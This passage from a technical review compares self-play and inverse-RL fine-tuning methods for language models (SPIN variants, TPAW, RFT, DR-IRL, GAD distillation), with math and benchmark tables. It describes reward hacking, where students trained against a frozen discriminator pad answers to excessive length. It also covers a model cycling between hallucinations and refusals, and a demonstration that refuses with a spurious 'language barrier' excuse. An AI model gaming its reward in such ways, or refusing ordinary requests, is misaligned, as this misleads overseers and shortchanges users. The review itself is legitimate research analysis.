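L_T-SPIN = −log σ( log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y_t|x) ) − 0.1 · log σ( log π(y_t|x) − log π(y₀|x) )

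The first term favours the demonstration over the latest output, and the second favours the latest output over the initial one. T-SPIN switches off the second term in the first round, when both outputs come from the same model. It also drops the reference model, so its implicit reward is the log-probability. The memory this saves roughly offsets the extra memory needed for the third answer.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* includes a version without the second comparison, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. These are the averages on Zephyr-7B, which started at 38.56:

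| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Without the second comparison | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

SPIN ended at 40.62. The second comparison therefore adds 1.68 points by the last round, nearly half of them from IFEval. But the version without this comparison dips only in the second round and scores best in the fifth. That counts against the paper's diagnosis that SPIN declined late because the gap between demonstrations and outputs vanished. This version's loss, like SPIN's, depends only on that gap, so it should have declined too if that were the cause.

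GSM8K and IFEval account for almost nine-tenths of T-SPIN's total gain, but part of the IFEval gain may be an artefact. Zephyr-7B started at 2.76 on IFEval, although Mistral-7B, the model it was trained from, scored 23.63. SFT on UltraChat200k, the same dialogues used to train Zephyr-7B, raised the score to 19.31. A prompt format different from the one Zephyr-7B had learned would explain both the low starting score and the increase after SFT, and some of T-SPIN's gain would then come from adapting to the new format. On Mistral-7B, where this problem does not arise, T-SPIN rose from 42.51 to 45.02, while SPIN ended at 42.32 and SFT with four times as many demonstrations reached 44.17.

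The second comparison assumes that after every round the model writes better answers than it did at the start, though not necessarily better than in the previous round. This is plausible for Mistral-7B, a base model. When asked for a thank-you card, it initially listed ten questions about the organisation, but after three rounds of T-SPIN it wrote a proper letter. But self-play can also make a model worse. With SPIN, Mistral-7B's average score was below its starting score in each of the last three rounds. If that happened with T-SPIN, the second term would favour the worse answers and reinforce the decline. Even when the model has improved on average, some of its initial answers will be better than its latest ones, and nobody checks for these cases.

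A more cautious design would compare the initial output with the demonstration, which would still penalise the initial model's faults in every round without assuming anything about the latest model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* attributes the gain to ranking the latest outputs over the initial ones, but the initial outputs might have helped just as much if used as ordinary historical negatives.

Dropping the reference model creates a theoretical problem. Without the second comparison, an ideal round gives

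π_next(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) / π_t(y|x)

If π_t already matches the demonstrator, the ratio is one for every answer, so the ideal next model makes all answers equally likely, including gibberish. The second comparison hardly changes this. In the three-answer example, if the latest model is at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the initial model was at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the full loss leads to about (0.354, 0.330, 0.316). T-SPIN is meant to remain stable at the demonstrator, but it moves away, while SPIN and SPACE both stay there.

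In practice, T-SPIN never gets near this ideal, and the version without a reference model scored higher in every round than a version that had the second comparison and kept the reference. The size of the log-probabilities probably explains why. Two long answers can differ by tens of nats, but a pair stops affecting training once the demonstration is a few nats more likely than the output. The loss therefore works like a threshold, correcting the pairs in which the output is more likely and leaving the rest alone. The method's stability then depends on stopping early, as SPIN's does at β = 0.1.

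### Several past rounds at once

Team-based self-play (TPAW), by Li and colleagues, combines older negatives with a direct remedy for falling demonstration probabilities. It takes negatives from the three latest models and also uses all three as reference models. Each pair therefore has three gaps, one for each reference model, and the loss is a weighted sum of three pairwise losses. This partly removes the mismatch between negatives and reference model in the official SPIN code.

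The reference model with the smallest gap gets the largest weight. For gaps of 0, 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Without the weights, training might focus too much on comparisons with older models, which earlier rounds have already covered.

A second rule is meant to keep the demonstrations from becoming less likely. If a demonstration is less likely than it was under the reference model, its reward is negative, and TPAW multiplies that reward by six. For example, rewards of −1 for the demonstration and −3 for the output give a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127 without the rule. With it, the gap is −3 and the loss is 3.049, so training pushes strongly to make the demonstration more likely again. Li and colleagues found that the average reward on demonstrations kept falling without the rule and rose above zero with it.

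After four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B, TPAW averaged 65.77 on the six original leaderboard benchmarks, against 64.88 for SPIN. On a harder set of six, TPAW averaged 20.84 and SPIN 19.60. TPAW peaked at 66.14 on the original set in the third round, then fell by more than SPIN did at any point in the experiment. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, TPAW averaged 57.76 on the original set and SPIN 57.61. The standard errors that Li and colleagues give for the individual benchmarks imply a standard error of about 0.5 for the average over these six, so we can conclude little from that 0.15-point difference.

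The same problem affects their test of the components, in which they trained and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K. After four rounds, the full method scored 56.94. Using one past model instead of three gave 55.65, and removing the rule that protects demonstrations gave 55.42. The standard error of each score is about 1.4, so each change lowered the score by roughly one standard error. In the second round, removing the protective rule raised the score from 55.19 to 56.18.

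TPAW also trained faster than SPIN. Its second round on Llama-3.1-8B took about seven hours, compared with almost fifteen for SPIN, even though TPAW uses more reference models. TPAW saves time by computing the reference models' log-probabilities once before training and then removing those models from memory, which a developer could also do with SPIN.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of past models and found that GSM8K accuracy fell slightly with more than three. They suggest that the earliest models' answers are poorer and so make less useful negatives. If so, fictitious play keeps too many past models, although a slight fall on one benchmark could also be due to chance.

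## A separate reward model trained against the current policy

SPIN and its variants use the policy's own log-probabilities as the reward, so they don't train a separate reward model. A developer can instead train a second network to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's outputs, use its scores to improve the policy, and repeat. The theory behind this approach is maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which also specifies which model should generate the negatives.

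### The gradient and its negatives

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most likely. Let θ be the weights of the reward model, and let π_θ be the best policy for the reward r_θ under the usual KL penalty. The objective is

maximise over θ: E_demo[ log π_θ(y|x) ]

This resembles the SFT objective, but θ can change the likelihood only by changing the reward. The closed-form solution for the best policy gives

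log π_θ(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r_θ(x, y)/β − log Z_θ(x)

The first term does not depend on θ. Differentiating the normalising term, log Z_θ(x), weights each answer's ∇r_θ/β by its probability under π_θ, so the gradient of the objective is

(1/β) · ( E_demo[ ∇r_θ(x, y⁺) ] − E_{π_θ}[ ∇r_θ(x, y⁻) ] )

Li, Li and colleagues (*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, 2024) and Zeng and colleagues both derive this result. The second average is over samples from π_θ, so the negatives must come from the best policy for the current reward. That policy changes with every update to the reward.

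In the example with three answers, suppose β = 1, the reference is the fine-tuned model, and the reward starts at zero everywhere. The best policy is then the fine-tuned model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the demonstrator gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A gradient step of size 1 raises the reward of A by 0.2 and lowers those of B and C by 0.1 each. The gradient reaches zero once the best policy matches the demonstrator, when the rewards are 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69 plus some constant. Further training doesn't change these rewards, whereas SPIN's reward would fall to zero in the next round.

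The objective gives no reason to expect a better policy than SFT would produce. If the reward can take any value, the formula can represent any policy that the reference model covers, so the highest achievable likelihood is the same as for SFT. Li and colleagues give an example in which the result differs from SFT's only because the reward is restricted to the range from 0 to R. The reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer, while the restricted reward gives it only e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), or 79 per cent when R/β is 2. Without the restriction, this probability would also approach 100 per cent. A real reward network has a looser restriction of this kind, because it cannot score every answer independently, and whether that helps is an empirical question.

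### What the pairwise loss changes

Nobody can sample from the exact best policy of a language model. Computing it requires a complete list of the options, as Zeng and colleagues note in their tutorial, and a language model has far too many possible answers to list. Developers therefore train the policy for a while on the current reward and use its outputs as negatives. *rePIRL* (2026) also samples from a policy that is not optimal, but corrects for this by weighting each sample by how much likelier it is under the best policy than under the one that produced it (importance weighting). *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) points out that when the reward and the policy are updated in turn, gradient steps of a hand-picked size may lower the likelihood of the demonstrations. Its method guarantees an improvement at every step, but only if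 the best policy is computed exactly.

Zeng and colleagues also replace the plain difference in rewards with the pairwise loss because, as in SPIN, the difference has no upper limit when the batch of negatives is fixed. In the exact method, the negatives change as soon as the reward does, which keeps the difference from growing without limit. Li, Zhang and colleagues keep the plain difference and add a penalty on squared rewards, weighted by c. The ideal reward is then (p − q) / (c(p + q)), which always lies between −1/c and 1/c.

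But the pairwise loss has a different optimum. Suppose β = 1, the fine-tuned model remains the reference, and each step reaches its optimum. In the first round, the fine-tuned model generates the negatives, the reward model learns the rewards 0.34, −0.41 and −0.69, and the policy reaches the demonstrator's distribution. In the second round, the positives and negatives have the same distribution, so the pairwise loss is lowest when every answer gets the same score. With a constant reward, the policy returns to the reference model, and the third round repeats the first. With the exact gradient, the policy would have stayed at the demonstrator's distribution once it got there.

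Real training stops far short of these optima. Zeng and colleagues train the reward model for one pass through the data per round, and in their dialogue experiment each round continues training the previous round's policy. Still, the example shows why a reward model can get worse when trained longer against a better policy.

The pairwise loss also doesn't depend on β, so its ideal rewards are always log(p/q). In the exact method the rewards settle at β · log(p/π_ref), so a weaker KL penalty leads to smaller rewards. Zeng and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their summarisation experiment, and at that value the ideal pairwise rewards from the first round would give A nearly all the probability.

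### An explicit and an implicit algorithm

Li and colleagues derived two algorithms from the gradient. Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains a separate reward model. In each of T rounds, the current policy generates negatives, the reward model takes K gradient steps on them, and reinforcement learning then updates the policy. Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) has no reward model and uses the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model as the reward.

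SPIN is a special case of IRFT. With T = 1, the starting model generates all the negatives once, and the logistic loss that Li and colleagues use in practice makes the procedure identical to SPIN's first round. Later rounds match less exactly because IRFT as written keeps one reference model throughout, while SPIN replaces it every round.

The implicit version also has a peculiarity that bears on how often to regenerate. Putting the log-ratio into the gradient gives

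E_demo[ ∇log π(y⁺|x) ] − E_π[ ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The second average is zero if the negatives come from the current policy, because probabilities sum to one and any increase must be balanced by decreases elsewhere. With fresh negatives at every step, the exact gradient is the same as that of SFT, and the negatives only add noise. The logistic loss weights pairs unequally once their gaps differ, but every gap is zero at the start of a SPIN round, so the first step is still an SFT step on average. The negatives affect the average update only after the policy has moved away from the model that generated them, and they then push it further from that model. An implicit reward therefore needs negatives that are slightly out of date, while a separate reward model can use current ones because its gradient on the policy's outputs does not average to zero.

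Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms approach a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes. The smallest expected squared gradient is at most of the order of

1/√(TK) + 1/T

They take this as support for a large K, since generating answers is slow. However, only a larger T reduces the second term, so the bound supports regenerating the negatives and is almost uninformative when T = 1. The proof also assumes a positive lower limit on the probability of an answer, and the bound loosens as that limit shrinks. For answers of several hundred tokens, the limit would be so small that the bound has little practical use.

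The RFT experiment used T = 1, so it does not test refreshing. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on 160,000 answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They then used Beaver-7B, a public reward model, to pick the 10,000 best of these answers for further training. RFT led to higher-scoring answers than SFT on the same 10,000, but the scores also came from Beaver-7B. A second test avoided this circularity by using pairs of answers that people had ranked. SFT gave the rejected answers higher probability on average, while RFT and IRFT gave higher probability to the preferred ones. None of the three methods used rejected answers in training.

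### How often to regenerate the negatives

Li and colleagues varied T in the implicit algorithm, using 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. With T = 5, for example, they split the data into five chunks and used the latest model to generate the negatives for each chunk before training on that chunk. Only runs with the same number of passes through the data are comparable. The table gives averages over the six leaderboard benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used for SPIN.

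| Passes through the data | Times negatives were generated (T) | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN, one round) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN, two rounds) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| 4 | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

Li and colleagues recommend T = 5 as a default, but the evidence for this is thin. On Zephyr-7B, five generations beat one by 0.39 points after two passes, but ten and two were level after four. The 0.39-point difference combines a gain of 3.4 on TruthfulQA with a loss of 2.4 on GSM8K, and it is smaller than the standard error of an average over the same benchmarks in the TPAW experiments, which was about 0.5. Pythia-1.4B hardly improved under any schedule. Its reported average for T = 16 appears to be wrong, since the six scores listed average 38.02, which would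 make the most frequent schedule the best one for Pythia.

On Zephyr-7B, the most frequent generation schedule scored worst at both budgets. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent generation adds variance. Another possible explanation comes from the link with SFT. Very fresh negatives would make IRFT behave more like SFT, and further SFT does little for this model. Both explanations are consistent with the scores.

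A run that updated only a small set of added weights gave a clearer result. After two passes, Zephyr-7B averaged 59.86 with SFT, 60.13 with T = 1 and 60.87 with T = 5. Li and colleagues also tested the models' implicit rewards on UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers they had not trained on. The reward favoured the preferred answer in 42.6 per cent of pairs for SFT, 42.8 per cent for T = 1 and 55.6 per cent for T = 5. This is the best evidence in the paper for regenerating more often, although 55.6 per cent is only a little better than guessing. The scores below 50 per cent suggest a systematic bias, perhaps towards shorter or longer answers.

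The same experiments cast some doubt on the size of SPIN's original gains. In the 2024 paper, one round raised Zephyr-7B's GSM8K score from 26.76 to 35.10. Li and colleagues started from a later version of the model, which scored 31.92, and one round of SPIN raised it only to 33.59. They believe Chen and colleagues used a checkpoint saved before the model's developers had finished training it. If so, ordinary training might have produced part of the original improvement without SPIN.

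### Two rounds with a separate reward model

Zeng and colleagues did refresh the negatives for a separate reward model. In their first experiment, the summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from 10,000 demonstrations that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote for online posts from the TL;DR dataset. In each round after SFT, the small model wrote new negatives, a reward model of the same size trained on pairs of demonstrations and negatives, and PPO updated the small model.

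The small model's win rate rose from 24 to 33 per cent, and the reward model agreed more often with human rankings of summaries as the rounds went on. The second result is more relevant here because the reward model was not trained on those rankings. However, the rankings did influence the demonstrations indirectly, because the 6.9-billion-parameter model that produced the demonstrations had been trained on human preferences. No run kept the original negatives, so the gains may have come from additional training rather than from the new negatives.

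The second experiment started from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on UltraChat and used UltraChat answers as demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues tested the rewards on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score; guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.29 | 50.11 | 62.15 | 74.08 | 55.91 |
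| SPIN, round 1 | 31.01 | 55.70 | 61.66 | 26.83 | 43.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.35 | 52.08 | 52.04 | 29.09 | 38.89 |
| Separate model, round 1 | 83.38 | 58.55 | 50.16 | 81.70 | 68.45 |
| Separate model, round 2 | 79.61 | 62.72 | 48.92 | 87.88 | 69.78 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, when the negatives were still outputs of the original fine-tuned model. The second round, with refreshed negatives, added 1.33 points. Reasoning and Chat Hard improved, but Chat and Safety declined.

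The serious failure was in safety, where the score fell from 62.15 to 48.92, leaving the final reward model no better than chance at picking the safer answer. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed this drop. UltraChat consists mostly of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and a reward model learns little about when to refuse if neither the demonstrations nor the negatives contain many refusals. New negatives for the same prompts would not fix that.

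The policy improved more steadily. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 and then 6.60, and its average on the six leaderboard benchmarks rose from 60.03 to 61.73 and then 62.76.

### Why SPIN is a poor control

SPIN did much worse in the second round of this experiment. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.16 after one round to 3.29 after two, and its leaderboard average ended at 59.84. Like the other method, SPIN takes its negatives from the latest model. In the first round, both methods generated negatives with the same fine-tuned Mistral model, yet their RewardBench averages already differed by almost 25 points, so something other than the negatives must explain most of that gap.

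The form of the reward is a possible explanation. The separate reward model adds an output layer that turns a language model's internal representation of an answer into a score, whereas SPIN uses its log-ratio. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two forms using the same data, loss and language model. It found that implicit rewards such as SPIN's tend to generalise worse because they rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens. SPIN's scores fit this explanation. Its second-round reward averaged 38.89, whereas a reward that had learned nothing would have scored near 50. The errors were so consistent that reversing every judgement would have raised the average to about 61, above the starting model.

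Zeng and colleagues also trained their policy differently from SPIN's, using online DPO. The policy wrote 32 answers to a prompt, then learned from the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. It could therefore reinforce its own good answers, while SPIN uses only the demonstrations as positives.

The SPIN run may also have gone wrong. In the original experiments, the second round raised the MT-Bench score to 6.65. In this run, it nearly halved the score and left GSM8K at 24.79, compared with 39.88 at the start. GSM8K accounts for 94 per cent of the final leaderboard gap between the two methods. Measuring the effect of the negatives would require training the same kind of reward model and policy twice, once with refreshed negatives and once with the original ones.

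### Refusals as demonstrations: DR-IRL

If UltraChat's lack of refusals caused the drop in safety, demonstrations of refusals should help. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (ICLR 2026). Their method, DR-IRL, trains a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, such as insults, crime and privacy. For each category, they collected 1,000 harmful requests and used refusals written by a language model, with brief reasoning, as the positives.

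The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the negatives. In the pseudocode, they are sampled from the current policy, which is updated after every round, as maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning requires. The appendix on training instead contrasts the refusals with samples from a reference policy, which it identifies as the original model. Because the descriptions disagree on whether the negatives are refreshed, DR-IRL's results are not evidence for either choice.

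In both descriptions, the reward models are fully trained before GRPO begins. On Llama-3.1-8B, they ranked the refusal above the model's own reply in 91.1 per cent of pairs. This ranking task is close to the one they were trained on, and a reward model could do well just by recognising the format of a refusal.

The policies did become more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On StrongReject, a jailbreak test scored from 0 to 1, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.81 after GRPO on an existing preference dataset, 0.89 with the new reward models, and 0.94 when DR-IRL also weighted prompts by difficulty. Qwen-2-7B scored 0.52, 0.60 and 0.88, so most of its gain came from the weighting. The runs behind the first and second scores used different training data as well as different rewards.

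Some of the demonstrations are also poor. In one published sample, the model responds to the prompt "Rural kids aren't as smart as city kids" by declining to answer because of a "language barrier". The loss trains the reward model to score that excuse above the negative in every pair, whichever model writes the negative.

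## Frozen or updated negatives: distilling a closed model with GAD

Zeng and colleagues refreshed the negatives for a separate reward model but had no run that kept the original ones. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. When the reward model was trained on one fixed student's outputs, the policy's responses were far too long within a few hundred steps. This didn't happen when the reward model kept training on the policy's latest outputs.

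### Learning from a teacher's text

In distillation, a small student model can learn from the probability that a larger teacher gives to every possible next token, but only if developers can run the teacher themselves. Companies that sell access to their models often provide only the generated text. In that case, the usual method is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which is SFT with the teacher's answers as demonstrations.

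Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) adds a discriminator. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra output layer for the score. During a warm-up of one pass through the data, the student learns from the teacher's answers by SFT. Meanwhile the discriminator learns, with the pairwise loss, to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Two more passes follow, in which each step handles 256 prompts:

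1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards to update the student.
3. The discriminator trains on pairs that set the teacher's answer against each of the eight.

The teacher answers each prompt only once, before training begins. The negatives, by contrast, always come from the current student.

### The frozen run

For the frozen run, Ye and colleagues gave the student one pass of SFT, then paused its training while they trained the discriminator for two passes on its outputs. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it with GRPO.

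In the frozen run, the student was hacking the reward after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to the LMSYS test prompts average 329 tokens, and training cut off every answer at 1,536. Ye and colleagues saw no such hacking with GAD and describe it as stable for thousands of steps. Their standard schedule has about 2,400 steps, and the roughly 1,600 after the warm-up are still about five times as many as the frozen run took to fail.

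GAD's answers did get longer, though. On the LMSYS test prompts, the five students averaged 372 to 439 tokens, 13 to 33 per cent more than the teacher. These figures may understate the growth during training, because Ye and colleagues reported only checkpoints whose answer length they considered acceptable.

The comparison is also not perfectly matched, because the frozen discriminator learned from a student that had finished SFT, while GAD's began learning from a student that was still changing. Switching off the discriminator's updates after GAD's own warm-up would have isolated the effect of freezing. The failure is also described only by answer length, with no quality scores reported for the frozen run.

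### Answers outside the range of the negatives

The frozen discriminator had learned from teacher and student answers of nearly the same length. The SeqKD students average 318 to 329 tokens on the LMSYS test prompts, almost the same as the teacher. The training data would have contained few 1,300-token answers to prompts that needed only 300, so the score of such an answer depended on how the discriminator extrapolated. If it had learned that slightly longer answers were slightly more likely to be the teacher's, it could have extrapolated from this weak clue and given a large reward for padding.

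Even a perfect discriminator can produce a reward that the policy can exploit. Suppose we add a padded fourth answer, D, to the three-answer example, and the demonstrator and the fine-tuned model each write it once in a thousand attempts. Its ideal reward is log(0.001/0.001), or 0, which is higher than the −0.41 for B, the plain right answer. With a frozen reward, D keeps that score however often the policy writes it. If the negatives come from the current policy, and that policy now writes D 20 per cent of the time, the ideal reward for D falls to log(0.001/0.2), or −5.3.

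The KL penalty did little to prevent the hacking. Ye and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, so a reward gain of 1 outweighs any divergence below 1,000 nats. A stronger penalty might have kept the frozen run within the range of its training data but slowed its improvement.

Updating also has a weakness, because padded answers disappear from the negatives once the policy stops writing them. Ma and colleagues therefore add historical negatives to GAD.

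### The same test with a readable reward

PARED offers a better-matched comparison because its reward uses only a few named features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the features are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, five topic proportions and the answer's length. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 4,000 GPT-5.1 answers written for adults or children. In each comparison, both runs started from the same model and fitted the first discriminator in the same way. One run then kept that discriminator fixed, while the other refitted it as the policy changed.

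When training started from an SFT model, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen discriminator, but only from 553 to 648 with the refitted one. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. Answers grew so much with the frozen discriminator because its weights favour length. For adult users, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the input of σ, ignoring interactions between length and the other features. Near the end of training, the frozen discriminator scored the policy's answer above a demonstration in about 92 per cent of random pairs.

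The table gives win rates against the original instruction-following model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ties excluded.

| Starting model | Length among the features? | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| SFT | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Freezing did serious damage in only one of the four cases, so old negatives alone were not enough to cause hacking. The reward also had to include a feature that the policy could push far beyond the values in the training data. Removing length from PARED solved most of the problem, but a neural discriminator like GAD's takes the whole answer as input, so a developer cannot simply delete a feature.

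The original model's answers lengthened much less than the SFT model's, even with length among the features. This is possibly because the first discriminator could distinguish the original model's answers from the demonstrations fairly well, but could barely distinguish the SFT model's. With few real differences to find in the SFT model's answers, it may have relied on accidental ones. If so, hard negatives make a frozen reward more fragile.

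PARED's refitting also gives half the weight to the initial data. Its success supports updating the reward, but not discarding all the old negatives.

### GAD against SeqKD

GPT-4o scored each student's answer and its own reference answer out of ten. The figures below are the student's score as a percentage of the two scores combined, so 50 means the two answers scored the same. "Other" is the average over Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna, three sets of prompts from outside the training data.

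| Student | LMSYS, before | SeqKD | GAD | Other, before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD did better in every case, and the largest student scored slightly above the teacher's 51.7 on LMSYS. The differences look small partly because of the scale. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, the rise from 49.2 to 50.8 for Qwen2.5-7B equals about half a point.

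Length may account for some of this lead. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, and GAD's answers were longer than SeqKD's on every test set. However, human judges also favoured GAD. In almost all comparisons with SeqKD or the original model, they preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30 per cent of the time.

GAD's advantage was less consistent in later reruns. Ma and colleagues trained two students with three random seeds each and used three judges. GAD's average lead over SeqKD ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller students, with one pass of adversarial training instead of two. GAD usually scored higher, but with Llama-3.2-1B on LMSYS it scored 42.57 to SeqKD's 43.04.

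These results measure the value of the whole method. SeqKD has no reinforcement learning, so GAD's lead over it can't show how much the updated negatives contributed.

### Warm-up and loss

Both parts of the warm-up helped. Without SFT for the student, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.7 on LMSYS instead of 50.8. Ye and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could then distinguish the student from the teacher too easily. Without warm-up for the discriminator, the score was 49.0, slightly below SeqKD, probably because the student's first updates relied on rewards from an untrained discriminator.

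Replacing the pairwise loss with the binary loss lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on LMSYS from 48.9 to 47.9. In theory, both losses lead to the same ideal reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so the gap must come from limited data or imperfect training.

The pairwise loss has its own drawback when combined with GRPO. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a fixed teacher score and a fixed student mean, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers tie. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 3 and two student answers score 1 each, the average loss is 0.127. If the student answers score 0 and 2 instead, which leaves their mean unchanged, the loss rises to 0.181. But GRPO standardises the student answers' scores, so when they are nearly tied it can magnify tiny, unreliable differences.

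In their run with Qwen2.5-3B, about 8.5 per cent of groups had a score spread below 15 per cent of the overall spread at that step. They added a penalty that pulls each group's scores towards a bell curve, then enlarged the bigger gaps before the GRPO update. These changes raised the LMSYS score from 48.44 to 50.19. The proof still allows an ideal discriminator to score student answers differently, because some resemble the teacher's more than others do and the density ratio separates them. Forcing a spread could therefore create score differences between equally good answers.

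### How much updating is enough?

Ye and colleagues tested only the two extremes, no updates and an update at every step. Since the hacking took about 300 steps to appear, refreshing the negatives every 50 or 100 steps might have prevented it. According to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), when the training data are preference labels, refreshing more often helps more, but retraining the models each time takes a lot of compute.

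Some methods decide when to update the discriminator based on its performance. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) updates VARL's discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs falls below a threshold. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) starts with one discriminator update for every five updates of its music policy. After 200 steps, it updates the discriminator only when the policy's recent average reward exceeds 1, which corresponds to the discriminator assigning roughly a 63 per cent probability that the music is real. These rules also keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from.

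Fixed negatives can work well if the policy does not search for high-scoring answers. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one answer per prompt from the student before any SFT on the teacher's answers. After SFT, they ran DPO with the teacher's answers as positives and these old answers as negatives. SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. DPO trains only on the stored pairs, so the policy never gets a reward for a new kind of answer it finds by sampling.

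Replacing SODA's negatives with outputs from step 100 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 49.2 to 48.5, and outputs from step 200 lowered it to 47.8. Chen, Wang and colleagues think this happened because the newer answers were less clearly worse than the teacher's. Their comparison with GAD is less controlled than these tests, because they copied GAD's scores from its original paper. They also gave the student three passes of SFT instead of one and generated test answers deterministically, while GAD's came from random sampling.

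GAD takes much longer to train than SODA and uses more memory. Training the 14-billion-parameter student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using eight H100s. GAD took about 40 hours and 50.4 GB of memory per GPU, while SODA took 4 hours and 36.6 GB.

Most of this difference probably doesn't come from updating the discriminator. With a frozen discriminator, the student must still generate eight answers per prompt, and the discriminator must score them. Updating adds the work of computing gradients and the memory to store them. The frozen run also needed two passes of discriminator training in advance, so freezing saved less than it might seem.

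Updating only part of the discriminator takes less compute. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* (2026), a smaller replication with GPT-5.2 as teacher and Qwen3-4B as student, updated only the discriminator's output layer after the warm-up. Answer length stayed stable over 2,400 steps, and the run took about ten hours on eight GPUs. Baseten did not test a fully frozen discriminator for comparison, so the student might have remained stable without those updates.

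## Replaying past negatives: the persistent-negative experiments

In GAD, Ye and colleagues train the discriminator only on the current student's answers, so a fault leaves the training data as soon as the student stops producing it. Ma and colleagues therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier steps. Their students scored one to two points higher than GAD's, though it is doubtful that retaining old faults was the reason.

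### Forgetting and cycling

Ma and colleagues consider a prompt with three kinds of answer: correct, hallucinated (made up but confident) and refusing. Suppose an early student often hallucinates, the discriminator learns to penalise hallucinations, and the student switches to refusals. The table gives each answer's probability and its ideal reward when the negatives come only from the later student and when they are an even mixture of outputs from the early and later students.

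| Answer | Teacher | Early student | Later student | Reward, fresh negatives | Reward, mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hallucinated | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| Refusing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −2.20 | −1.61 |

With fresh negatives, a hallucination scores 2.20 above a refusal. If GRPO standardises the rewards for one copy of each answer, the hallucination's standardised reward is 0.45, so the update makes hallucinations more likely again. With mixed negatives it is −0.71, and only the correct answer becomes more likely. A student trained on fresh negatives may therefore alternate between hallucinating and refusing, which is called cycling.

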